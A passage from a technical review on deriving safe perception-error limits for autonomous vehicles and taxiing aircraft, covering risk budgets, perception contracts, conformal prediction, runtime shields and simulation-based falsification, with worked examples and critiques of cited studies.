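| Contribution per approach | 1.12×10⁻⁵ | 8.86×10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98×10⁻⁵ per approach. To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assume that intersections are 500 metres apart and that there is a stopped car at each one. The approaching car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so 0.0022 of all frames end such an approach. They set the probability of a crash, given the errors, to 1. Multiplying the three values gives 2.20×10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, plus the residual, which they do not quantify.

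### From frames to hours

The bound of 2.20×10⁻⁷ is per frame, so it is not directly comparable with an hourly budget such as 10⁻⁷. At 36,000 frames per hour, it amounts to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours. Calculating from the 80 intersections that the car passes in an hour at 40 km/h gives the same figure.

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound, although the detector missed fewer cars in them than in normal scenes. With only 67 crowded frames, the confidence interval is wide, and the binomial formula magnifies the difference between 0.067 and 0.110 into a factor of 180. If Salay and colleagues had used the measured rates instead of the bounds, the total would have been about 170 times lower, with less than 1% of it from crowded scenes. Testing the same network on as many crowded frames as normal ones would reduce the bound about ninefold if the miss rates stayed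 the same. Collecting data is therefore more urgent than retraining the detector for crowds, which is what a developer would do after reading the table as a list of the detector's weaknesses.

The bound for crowded scenes should be even higher. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider adequate above 30 frames, but the miss rate of 0.045 comes from only three misses in 67 frames. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence has an upper limit of about 0.154. Using that value raises the final bound about 16-fold, to roughly one crash in eight hours.

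Even this treats the 67 frames as independent observations. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested the same type of detector on KITTI and counted each recorded drive, not each frame, as one unit. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below α takes about 3/α independent units, even if none contains an error. A limit of 1% therefore requires about 300 drives, but the KITTI validation set has 45. Patel and Jung studied false detections, but the same minimum applies to misses.

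#### Misses that come together

The linking expression also assumes independence, and the assumption matters more there. If the detector detects a given car in all frames of an approach or in none, as in the taxiway-sign example, the bound rises by a factor of about 700, to more than five crashes an hour. Salay and colleagues concede that if the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it.

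Counting scattered misses has the opposite effect, because the tracker drops a car only after nine misses in a row. If misses were independent, at a rate of 0.067, nine in a row would occur in about one approach in a billion, about 10,000 times less often than the formula's 14 misses in any order. So the calculation greatly overestimates the risk from scattered misses, which are harmless, and greatly underestimates the risk from persistent ones. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, so 0.008 crashes per hour is not a reliable upper bound without a model of correlated errors fitted to recordings of whole approaches.

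Setting the last factor to 1 is also pessimistic, and a team could instead measure it in simulation. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the lead vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds during simulated highway driving, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. That percentage applies to one controller and one set of traffic situations, so a team would have to measure its own.

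### Hours between failures

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, proposed a shorter chain for estimating an automated vehicle's mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision:

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂, and MTBF = 1/λ

Here λ₁ is the rate of errors that make a situation look more dangerous than it is, such as phantom cars, and λ₂ is the rate of errors that make it look safer, such as missed objects. The factors p₁ and p₂ are the shares of driving time in which an error of each kind would cause a collision.

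Their example is highway driving, and it considers only misses. In German accident statistics, people have one severe crash per 130,000 hours on such roads, so Oboril and colleagues set a target of one per million hours. From drone recordings of German highways they estimated how often a car is close behind a slower or braking vehicle:

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
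|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 |

Multiplying across the rows and adding the results gives p₂ = 0.199. The permitted rate of severe misses is therefore 10⁻⁶ / 0.199, or 5.0×10⁻⁶ per hour. At ten frames a second, that is about one severe miss in seven billion frames.

Oboril and colleagues also used the model to predict a crash rate from the errors of a detector, PointPillars. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. At that rate of 12.1 missed frames per hour, the model predicts a severe collision every 0.4 hours. This crash rate is about 300 times ISCaP's bound for the same type of detector. The roads and recordings differ, and so does the treatment of time. ISCaP counts a hazard only after 14 misses, while Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as a new situation, so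 one miss of 17 frames counts the same as 17 isolated ones. If they had counted the three events instead, the predicted interval between collisions would have been 2.3 hours. They acknowledge the problem and plan to include the duration of errors.

Multiplying λ by p also assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently. Heavy rain can break this assumption, because it both hides cars and lengthens stopping distances. ISCaP can account for this, since it estimates how often each viewing condition occurs within the scenario.

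Oboril and colleagues also leave out planning errors, arguing that a planner can follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances, and will then drive safely if perception is correct. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), by contrast, the failure rate of the driving policy had the largest effect on safety. In that model, perception failures were rare, and the policy had a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ even when it received a correct and timely detection. The ranking depends on these inputs, but it shows how an error budget that reserves nothing for planning could allow too many perception errors.

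### Limits by distance and by sensor

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, contains a decomposition of its own. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a similar formula:

λ = Σ P(error) × P(dangerous situation | error) × P(no control | situation) × P(harm | no control)

They call their use of it a Bayesian model because it chains conditional probabilities. To make it more precise, they divide the road ahead into eight zones of 25 metres and estimate from traffic recordings how often a miss in each zone would lead to a collision. The total budget is 6.8×10⁻⁷ per hour, derived from the US accident rate. They then use an optimiser to find the limits that need the least test driving, with the requirement that the limits loosen with distance. For misses that last one second, the limits are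 5.08×10⁻⁶ per hour within 25 metres, 5.87×10⁻⁶ between 25 and 50 metres, and 1.56×10⁻³ between 175 and 200 metres, which is about 300 times the limit for the nearest zone.

Yu and colleagues set a maximum position error instead of a rate. They consider a car at 130 km/h behind one at 80 km/h, for which RSS requires a gap of 109.4 metres, and accept a collision at a speed difference of up to 50 km/h. This permits a position error of 17 metres. As a check, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared is still travelling at about 51 km/h when it is 17 metres short of stopping. They then derive a maximum speed error of about 10 km/h, which keeps the resulting position error below 17 metres.

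This result depends largely on what impact is considered acceptable. Oboril and colleagues classify a collision as severe if the speed difference is at least 30 km/h, and using that threshold would reduce the permitted position error to about 6 metres. Yu and colleagues also report that the permitted error is smaller than 17 metres for other combinations of speeds, so 17 metres is not a safe limit for every combination.

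#### Dividing a limit with Shapley values

The limit for a zone applies to the output of the tracker, which combines a camera detector and a lidar detector. To divide this limit between the detectors, Yu and colleagues use *Shapley values*, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among players. Each player's value is the difference it makes to the result, averaged over all possible groups of the other players. Here the players are the box accuracy, miss rate and false positive rate of each detector.

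The team disturbed the detectors' outputs, ran the tracker on them and fitted a linear model to its miss rate:

tracker miss rate = φ₀ + Σⱼ φⱼzⱼ

The base rate φ₀ is 0.048, each zⱼ is the level of one quality measure, and each φⱼ is its Shapley value. This value is 0.023 for misses by the lidar detector and 0.003 for misses by the camera detector, so lidar misses matter nearly eight times as much. An optimiser then searched for the least demanding combination that would bring the tracker below 5.87×10⁻⁶. It assigned miss rates of 3.49% to the lidar detector and 9.67% to the camera detector. It also assigned them false positive rates of 68% and 74%, because false positives hardly affect the number of misses. A team would need to add a separate limit on false positives before using these numbers.

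The Shapley values are a sensible guide to which detector to improve first. They are much less convincing as proof that the tracker meets its limit, because a straight line fitted to error rates of several per cent is too imprecise to resolve differences of a few millionths. Yu and colleagues tested the allocation and report a miss rate of 1.38×10⁻⁴ per frame, which they say meets the requirement. But the limit is 5.87×10⁻⁶ per hour. The reported figure is more than 20 times larger even before the units are converted, and at KITTI's ten frames a second it amounts to about five missed frames an hour. The limit also concerns misses that last a full second, and the test does not establish how often those occur.

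### Hazards nobody listed

These calculations cover only the hazards that someone has identified. ISCaP does set aside part of the budget, called the residual, for the rest. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the residual on a list of pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety agency NHTSA, which accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves 0.6% uncovered.

That percentage is a share of crashes, so it has to be multiplied by a crash rate. Human drivers on German highways have one severe crash per 130,000 hours, which would make the residual rate about 5×10⁻⁸ per hour. Salay and colleagues note that this relies on human crashes being a good guide to those of automated cars. That is doubtful, because a network can overlook a car in plain view, which an attentive driver rarely does.

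Test driving provides more direct evidence, since a car on the road meets listed and unlisted hazards alike. A bound on all its crashes is therefore also a bound on the residual. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the formula from ISO 21448 for the amount of driving needed without a single event:

τ = −ln(α) / A

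A is the acceptable rate and α is the permitted probability of passing a system whose rate exceeds A. If A is 10⁻⁷ per hour and α is 0.05, τ is 30 million hours, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 cars. If a dangerous event occurs, the test fails, and the developers may have to modify the system and start again. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten such tests, including simulation and splitting risk into factors, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

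Engineers can more easily gather evidence from the rate at which new kinds of event still turn up. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method that estimates the total probability of everything missing from a sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If engineers sorted 10,000 dangerous encounters into types and 20 of the types had occurred only once, the next encounter would have about a 0.2% chance of being a new type. The method estimates how common unlisted hazards are, but not how often they end in a crash. It also assumes that future driving resembles the recordings.

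The estimate may fall very slowly if many hazards are each extremely rare. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), it could then be too expensive to find enough of them before release. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that some of this risk may therefore remain after deployment. It cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires manufacturers to track safety indicators in the field and use what they learn to improve the system.

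## Deriving tolerable perception errors from the controller

A risk budget limits how often dangerous perception errors may occur, so applying it requires knowing which errors are dangerous. Salay and colleagues identified them for one scenario, the approach to a stopped car. Rueß and Burton describe a more general backward calculation, which control theory can turn into a limit on the perception error at each state.

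### Working backwards from safety

The first step is to choose an *invariant set* R, a set of safe states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. R is usually smaller than the set of all safe states. For example, a car may still be in its lane but heading towards the kerb so fast that no steering command can keep it in the lane. The car has not yet broken any requirement, but its state can't belong to R. Engineers normally compute R assuming that the controller knows the true state.

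The second step brings perception back in. For each true state x in R, engineers collect every perception output y that leads to a next state inside R:

M(x) = { y : f(x, g(y)) ∈ R }

This M is the most permissive *perception contract* for the chosen R. Miao and colleagues define a perception contract as any function that assigns a set of outputs to each true state and meets two conditions:

- **Correctness:** for every x in R and every y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.
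- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every environment e in a stated range, the real perception output h(x, e) lies in M(x).

Together, conformance and correctness guarantee safety for as long as the system runs. If the car starts in R, the perception output is in M(x) by conformance, so the next state is also in R by correctness, and the same argument applies at every later step. Correctness depends only on the controller and the physics of the car, so the network, the camera and the weather matter only for conformance.

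A contract also fills the four blanks in the sentence about permitted errors. The inputs are all images taken from states in R within the stated environments, and an error is any output outside M(x). The longest tolerable run of errors and their permitted frequency are both zero. This is much stricter than the budgets in the previous section, because a single error invalidates the proof even if the car recovers.

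### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the lane's centre. The network reports x + e, where e now stands for the perception error and not the environment. At each step, the controller moves the car back by a fraction k of the reported distance, while wind and the slope of the road push it by up to 0.2 metres either way:

x⁺ = x − k(x + e) + w

Let R be all positions with |x| ≤ r, where r is 0.9 metres. (The car in the York lane-centring study had 0.95 metres on each side.) Rearranging gives x⁺ = (1 − k)x − ke + w. For k between 0 and 1, the worst case is a car at the edge of R with the error and the wind both pushing it outwards. It stays in R if (1 − k)r + k|e| + w ≤ r, where w is now the largest push, and therefore if:

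|e| ≤ r − w/k

If k is greater than 1, the car overshoots the centre, and the limit becomes ((2 − k)r − w)/k. The table also shows the full contract at two positions. A positive error means that the network estimates the car's position too far to the right.

| k | Limit that works everywhere in R | Tolerable errors at the centre | Tolerable errors at the right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 m | −1.40 to 1.40 m | −0.50 to 2.30 m |
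| 1 | 0.70 m | −0.70 to 0.70 m | −0.70 to 0.70 m |
| 1.5 | 0.17 m | −0.47 to 0.47 m | −0.77 to 0.17 m |

The requirement on the network therefore depends on the controller. A network whose error can reach 0.6 metres in either direction is safe with k = 1 and unsafe with the other two values. If the control team raises k from 1 to 1.5 to make the steering more responsive, the perception team's limit becomes four times stricter, even though the network is unchanged. The more dangerous direction of error also changes. At the right edge, the gentle controller fails if the network underestimates the distance from the centre, because the car then corrects too little. The aggressive controller is less tolerant of overestimates, which make the car swing across to the other side.

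A single limit is simple to test but excludes many errors that the controller could tolerate. With k = 0.5, it forbids errors above 0.5 metres everywhere, although a car at the centre could tolerate an error of 1.4 metres.

### Building the margin into the controller

The example takes the controller as given. An alternative is to measure the network's error first and design a controller that can tolerate it. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach and deals with a circular problem it creates. A network is most accurate close to its training data, so its errors stay small only if the car stays near the states in that data, which in turn requires small errors.

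They described each half of the circle with an inequality:

error ≤ e₀ + S × distance

distance ≤ d₀ + Φ × error

Here e₀ is the largest error on the training data, and S is how quickly the error grows with distance from it. The distance d₀ is how far the car would stray from the data with perfect perception, and Φ is how strongly the car's state responds to perception errors. If S × Φ is less than 1, substituting the second inequality into the first gives:

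error ≤ (e₀ + S d₀) / (1 − S Φ)

(The theorem in the 2019 version omits the S before d₀, but these two inequalities require it.) Suppose e₀ is 0.05 metres, d₀ is 0.3 metres and Φ is 2. With S = 0.2, the error can't exceed 0.18 metres. With S = 0.4, the bound rises to 0.85 metres, and with S = 0.5 there is no bound. A team with a finished controller can use the formula to set a limit on S for the network.

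Dean and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with a network trained on about 30,000 images around a fixed route. Controllers designed with the condition kept the simulated vehicle near the training data. Two standard designs without it let the vehicle drift away until perception failed.

S is the hardest quantity to obtain. Dean and colleagues estimate it from the steepest change in error among closely spaced samples around each training point, then add a margin that assumes a certain smoothness. Spacing the samples at a tenth of the neighbourhood's radius requires about 100 samples per training point for a state with two dimensions and about a million for one with six. The method also assumes linear dynamics, which describe a car only approximately.

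Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the idea to nonlinear systems. A *control barrier function* b(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller may let b fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero as the system approaches the edge. If the estimated state may be wrong, the controller must keep an extra margin that grows with the possible error. Solving for the error gives the largest one that the method can tolerate at each state:

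ε(x) < ½ × max{ A(x)/L₁ , B(x)/L₂ }

A(x) measures how strongly the controls can change b, and B(x) measures the margin by which the system would satisfy the rule with no control. L₁ and L₂ bound how quickly A and B vary between states. The tolerance is therefore large where the motors or brakes are effective, or where the system is safe without them.

The formula also implies a requirement on the training data. Under a simple model of learning, the network needs the most examples near states where the tolerable error is smallest. If the tolerance left after subtracting an unavoidable part of the error is halved at some state, the network needs four times as many examples nearby.

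In simulation, the method kept a Segway balanced within its safe set when its measured pitch angle was off by a constant 0.2, while a standard barrier controller left the set. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and pitch. But the largest error in the successful run was 0.201, and the controller was designed for errors of at most 0.2, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. The run stayed safe because the bounds are cautious. The team also estimated constants such as L₁ on a grid of states, so even the correctness half of this example depends partly on sampling.

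### Contracts for existing controllers

Developers often already have a controller and want to know which perception errors it can tolerate. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes this for a lane-tracking vehicle that uses LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, and for a robot that follows rows of corn.

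They divide the state space into cells and, in each cell, fit a linear formula to the network's outputs to capture its typical bias. They then analyse the controller's program to find the largest set of outputs around that formula for which the system stays safe. The result is a simple substitute for perception that is safe by construction. Its shape depends on both the network's typical errors and the errors the controller can tolerate, whereas a contract computed from the controller alone might allow large errors to the left when the network's errors are all to the right.

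Hsieh and colleagues use simulated images to estimate how often the real network's outputs fall inside the substitute's sets, a share they call the *precision*. In some parts of the state space it was over 90%, with a probability of at least 0.9. They conclude that the whole system is safe there because the substitute probably covers the real network. This conclusion is too generous, because a precision of 90% still allows one output in ten to fall outside the set. At ten frames a second, that is one frame every second, and the proof does not cover those frames.

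They also found low precision in some very safe states, such as when the car is in the middle of the lane and parallel to it. This seems to conflict with the lane-keeping example above, where the centre tolerates the largest errors when k = 0.5. But a stricter rule, such as requiring every step to bring the car closer to the centre, would have this effect, because a car that is already there can only move away. A low score may therefore come from an unnecessarily strict contract or from a poor network.

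*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) generates contracts automatically for the same two kinds of vehicle, and reports that the contracts also held up well on test images collected while the systems were running. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) searches for the conditions in which a contract can hold, for an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Its algorithm refines the contract using both data and the safety requirement, and returns a set of states and environments in which the aircraft can land safely. It also identified a low sun as a condition that might break the requirement.

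This gives engineers a second way to repair a failed derivation. If the network doesn't conform in low sun, they can remove low sun from the operational design domain instead of improving the network. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach with contracts that must also ensure the aircraft converges on its intended path. An ordinary contract would allow an aircraft to stay inside a safe corridor without ever settling on the runway's centre line.

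### The weakest assumption for TaxiNet

The most detailed example of a requirement derived this way is for TaxiNet, Boeing's neural network for taxiing aircraft. A controller steers the aircraft using the network's two outputs, the distance from the centre line in metres and the heading error in degrees. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that the prototype met its specification in only 55% of simulated runs, and in 86% after retraining.

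Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, asked what any network in TaxiNet's place would have to do to keep the aircraft within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the coarsest version of their model, the position is left, centre or right and the heading is left, straight or right, so there are nine possible outputs. The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight.

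They leave the network out of the model and let its outputs take any value. A program then finds every sequence of outputs that could lead to a violation and forbids them. What remains is the *weakest assumption*: every network that satisfies it is safe in the model, and every network that violates it can cause a failure. From a version that also tracks the true position and heading, they extract requirements for single images:

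| True position and heading | Commands that keep the aircraft safe | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing right | Left or straight | 6 of 9 |
| Right, straight | Left or straight | 6 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | Left only | 3 of 9 |

The rules for the left side mirror these. In the original units, the last row covers an aircraft 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the centre line and pointing 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right. The network may report this correctly, or it may wrongly report "right, straight" or "centre, pointing right", because all three answers make the controller turn left. If the network instead reports that the aircraft is on the right and pointing left, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

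A plain accuracy score gives all these mistakes equal weight, so we can't tell from the low heading accuracy that Watson and colleagues measured on dark images how many of the errors are dangerous. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the derived rules to help write requirements for the network.

The rules are only as good as the model of the aircraft, which is very simple. It contains no wind, so an aircraft that starts on the centre line and always goes straight never leaves it. A network that outputs "centre, straight" for every image therefore satisfies the weakest assumption. It does violate the rules for single images, because they also cover positions that the aircraft would never reach with this network. The model's grid is also too coarse. An aircraft 7.9 metres from the centre line and pointing 30 degrees outwards falls into the same cell as one at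 2.8 metres, and the model assumes that a left turn saves both.

A finer grid reduces the second problem, and the computation remains modest. With 101 position intervals instead of three, the model of the controller and aircraft grows from 99 states to 92,709, but the assumption on the network's outputs grows only from 7 to 301. The program computes this assumption in about 82 seconds. This suggests the controller side of the derivation is manageable for small systems. But a car in traffic has many more state variables, and the size of a grid grows exponentially with their number.

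### Error limits that hold with a stated probability

A contract requires that the network's error never exceed a limit, which testing cannot establish. *Conformal prediction* gives a weaker guarantee that data can support. To bound the next error with 95% probability, engineers collect 99 errors from comparable situations, sort them and take the 95th smallest. This works for any network, provided that the new situation and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

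Successive frames on a drive are not exchangeable. A common solution is to treat each complete run as one sample, bound the error at every step separately and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. For a run of 100 steps and an overall probability of 95%, each step needs a bound that holds with 99.95% probability. Such a bound requires at least 1,999 calibration runs, compared with at least 19 for bounding a single step with 95% probability. The resulting bounds are often so wide that the predicted positions of the car spread over the whole road.

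*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces this waste by setting a separate error limit for each region of the state space. Images may blur at high speed, for example, so a single limit for all speeds would be too loose for a slow car. A search algorithm chooses the regions to minimize the set of positions that the car could reach. In tests on a simulated car that climbs a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the reachable sets were much smaller than with limits that varied only by time.

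The calculation here goes forwards, from measured errors to the states the system can reach. If none of these states is unsafe, the measured limits serve as a contract for runs of a fixed length. But with a 95% guarantee, one run in 20 may exceed the limits. Lowering that to one in ten million would take about ten million calibration runs.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) uses the same statistics while the system is operating. For each image, perception returns a set of possible states instead of one. A *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe commands, permits a command only if it would be safe in every state in the set. For instance, if TaxiNet's set includes both "pointing right" and "pointing straight", the shield blocks any command that would be unsafe in either case. In the paper's taxiing study, this reduced the probability of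 reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that used a single estimate.

Scarbro and colleagues' proof for a whole run covers only perfect perception. If each permitted command carries a risk of at most λ, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 9.5%. The proof also assumes that the shield always permits at least one command, but the shield is more likely to block every command as the sets grow. With a real network, they aim for a guarantee on each command, but even this needs calibration data that match the situations the shielded aircraft will meet, and the shield changes which situations those are.

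### Correcting perception while the car is driving

A contract starts from the true state, which a moving car doesn't know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore learns a function in the other direction, from a perceived value to its possible error. Miao and colleagues (2026; draft online in 2024) build on this by estimating the set of true states that could have produced each perception output. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states.

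They tested this on cruise control with lane keeping in CARLA, using LaneNet and the object detector YOLO. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With the real networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

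The results differ sharply by controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios that the correction made safe |
|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |
| Modified Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 |

The networks, roads and weather were the same in each row, so the difference comes from the controller, as in the lane-keeping example.

Miao and colleagues prove that the correction preserves safety if the estimated set always contains the true state. They trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when the set missed the true state. On their test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses occurred independently from frame to frame, a run of 100 frames would have about a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding them all. The theorem can then hardly explain the 33 successes, unless the misses were concentrated in the failed runs. More likely, many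 misses were small or occurred when the car had room to spare.

The proof also assumes that a command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in every less risky one. This makes sense for braking, because braking hard enough to stop within 10 metres is also enough when the gap is 20 metres. It is less convincing for steering. In the lane-keeping example with k = 1, suppose the network estimates that the car is 0.1 metres right of the centre. With errors of up to 0.7 metres, the car could be anywhere from 0.6 metres left to 0.8 metres right. The controller responds to the riskiest position, 0.8 metres right, by moving the car 0.8 metres to the left. If the car was really 0.6 metres left, this takes it 1.4 metres from the centre and out of its lane, whereas it would have stayed inside R without the correction.

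### One half proved, the other half sampled

In all these methods, correctness is easier to prove than conformance. Correctness involves a few physical quantities and a controller whose program engineers can read, so existing tools can often prove it for a given model of the vehicle. Conformance involves every image the camera could produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of TaxiNet against its assumption infeasible, and Hsieh and colleagues consider a proof that their substitute covers the real network well beyond current techniques. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) bounds the images for certain geometric changes, but most teams run the network on sample images and count the violations.

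If the network violates its contract in a fraction p of frames, the probability of at least one violation in n frames is at most n × p. Unlike the binomial formulas in the previous section, this bound holds even when errors cluster. At 36,000 frames an hour, a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires p to be below about 3×10⁻¹². Showing this with 95% confidence takes about a trillion independent frames without a violation. That is 30 million hours of footage, the same amount as the test drive that Betschinske and colleagues calculated for the whole car.

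The contract therefore doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed to show a very low failure rate. But it lets engineers test conformance on recorded or simulated images with known positions, without driving the car again each time they retrain the network. Each violation also gives developers a specific image and state where the network needs work.

Sampling more frames from the same conditions doesn't show how the network performs in other conditions. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of states and outputs in three hours of simulated driving, on three roads and in 20 weather settings. If none of the settings included snow, these data provide no evidence about it. The controller can cause a similar gap, because it determines which states the car visits. Dean and colleagues warn in a 2019 paper that data collected with one controller will differ from what the network sees with the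 next. A team that retunes the steering may have to repeat the conformance tests and recalculate the contract, unless the original samples covered all of R.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work on perception contracts had not examined what happens when the images change in this way. They propose a guarantee in two layers. The first is a conditional safety guarantee, for example that the system is safe in at least 95% of runs if the new environment fits the model of perception errors. The second is the probability that it does fit, based on runs in the new environment. If perception behaves differently in fog, that probability falls and engineers can see that the original guarantee no longer applies. But to calculate the probability, they first need recordings from the fog with the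 car's true positions.

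## Using simulation to find which perception errors cause accidents

Engineers can run the whole driving loop in a simulator and look for the perception errors that end in a collision. The simulator records the true position of every object, can produce fog on demand and lets a car crash without hurting anyone. This approach works for planners and vehicles too complicated for the methods in the previous section, because it doesn't require an invariant set or equations simple enough to analyse. But each simulation covers only one run, so the results don't prove that the system is safe.

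### Searching for a crash

*Falsification* is an automated search for a scenario in which a system breaks its requirement. Engineers begin by writing the requirement in a formal language such as *signal temporal logic* (STL), which combines inequalities about measured quantities with operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). This formula requires a car to stay clear of a pedestrian for ten seconds:

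G[0,10] (gap > 0)

A program then gives each simulated run a *robustness score*, which measures how far the run is from violating the formula. For "gap > 0", the score at any moment is the gap itself. "Always" takes the lowest score in the time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. A negative score means the run violated the requirement.

The gently braking car from the first section is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If the network detects the pedestrian at once, the car stops 5.9 metres short, so the score is 5.9. Each missed frame reduces the score by 1.4. Four misses give a score of 0.3, and five give −1.1, because the simulated car stops past the pedestrian's position. Since the score falls with each miss, a search program can use it to decide which direction to search in, whereas a pass-or-fail result would be the same for zero to four misses.

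The scenario also needs adjustable parameters, such as the car's speed, the time of day and the moment when the pedestrian steps out. An optimiser chooses values for them, runs the simulation, and uses the resulting score to pick new values that are predicted to lower the score. It stops when the score turns negative or the time runs out. Each negative score comes with a *counterexample*, a complete record of the failing run that engineers can replay.

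A search that finds no failures proves little about how safe the car is. If engineers draw 4,000 scenarios at random and the car passes all of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.075% of such scenarios. An optimiser doesn't draw its scenarios at random, so engineers can't conclude even that much when it finds no failures.

### Perfect perception and always-wrong perception

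The search becomes much harder when the parameters include every possible camera image. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid most of this space by asking first where perception matters:

1. Simulate the car with a classifier that is always right. If it still crashes from some starting state, perception is not to blame.
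2. Simulate it with a classifier that is always wrong. If it stays safe from some starting state, the classifier makes no difference there.
3. Keep the starting states that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with always-wrong perception. These form the *region of uncertainty*.
4. Search the real network for pictures from this region that it misclassifies.
5. Run the full system on those pictures to see whether it crashes.

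The main example is an emergency braking system in a car that starts up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, travelling at up to 40 mph. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on an image classifier to warn it, so the search only needs to cover cases where the car starts more than 30 metres away.

Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to recognise cars in either lane and to miss them in the middle of the road. They fed some of these pictures back into the simulation:

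| Starting speed and distance | Position of the other car in the picture | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Far right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Far left | 12.41 |

The score is the smallest distance between the cars in metres, so the simulated car ran about 24 metres past the obstacle in each failure. Moving the other car sideways in the picture prevented the collision. Some other suspected failures were harmless. For example, a start at 28 mph and 50 metres scored 9.93. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but the error had no effect because radar covers that distance.

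The classifier must therefore recognise cars in the region of uncertainty, but its errors elsewhere don't matter. This requirement depends heavily on the simulated controller. A car travelling at 25 mph that begins to brake at 30 metres needs a deceleration of only 2.1 metres per second squared to stop, which ordinary brakes can easily provide. So the controller must react late, brake weakly or let the car speed up first. Engineers could probably remove this failure by making the controller respond faster to the radar, without retraining AlexNet.

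The method also assumes that being wrong all the time is the worst a classifier can do, which isn't always true. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left while another approaches at 50 km/h from 100 metres away, and the turn takes four seconds. With perfect perception, the car waits. If the detector never sees the other car, the waiting car turns at once and is clear about three seconds before the other arrives. But if the detector sees the other car for four seconds and then loses it, the waiting car turns into its path. The simulations with perfect and always-wrong perception both end safely, so the method would drop this starting state from the search. Dreossi and colleagues note that engineers can skip the always-wrong simulation and search every state that is safe with perfect perception, which would include this one but make the search larger.

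### Failures of the taxiing network

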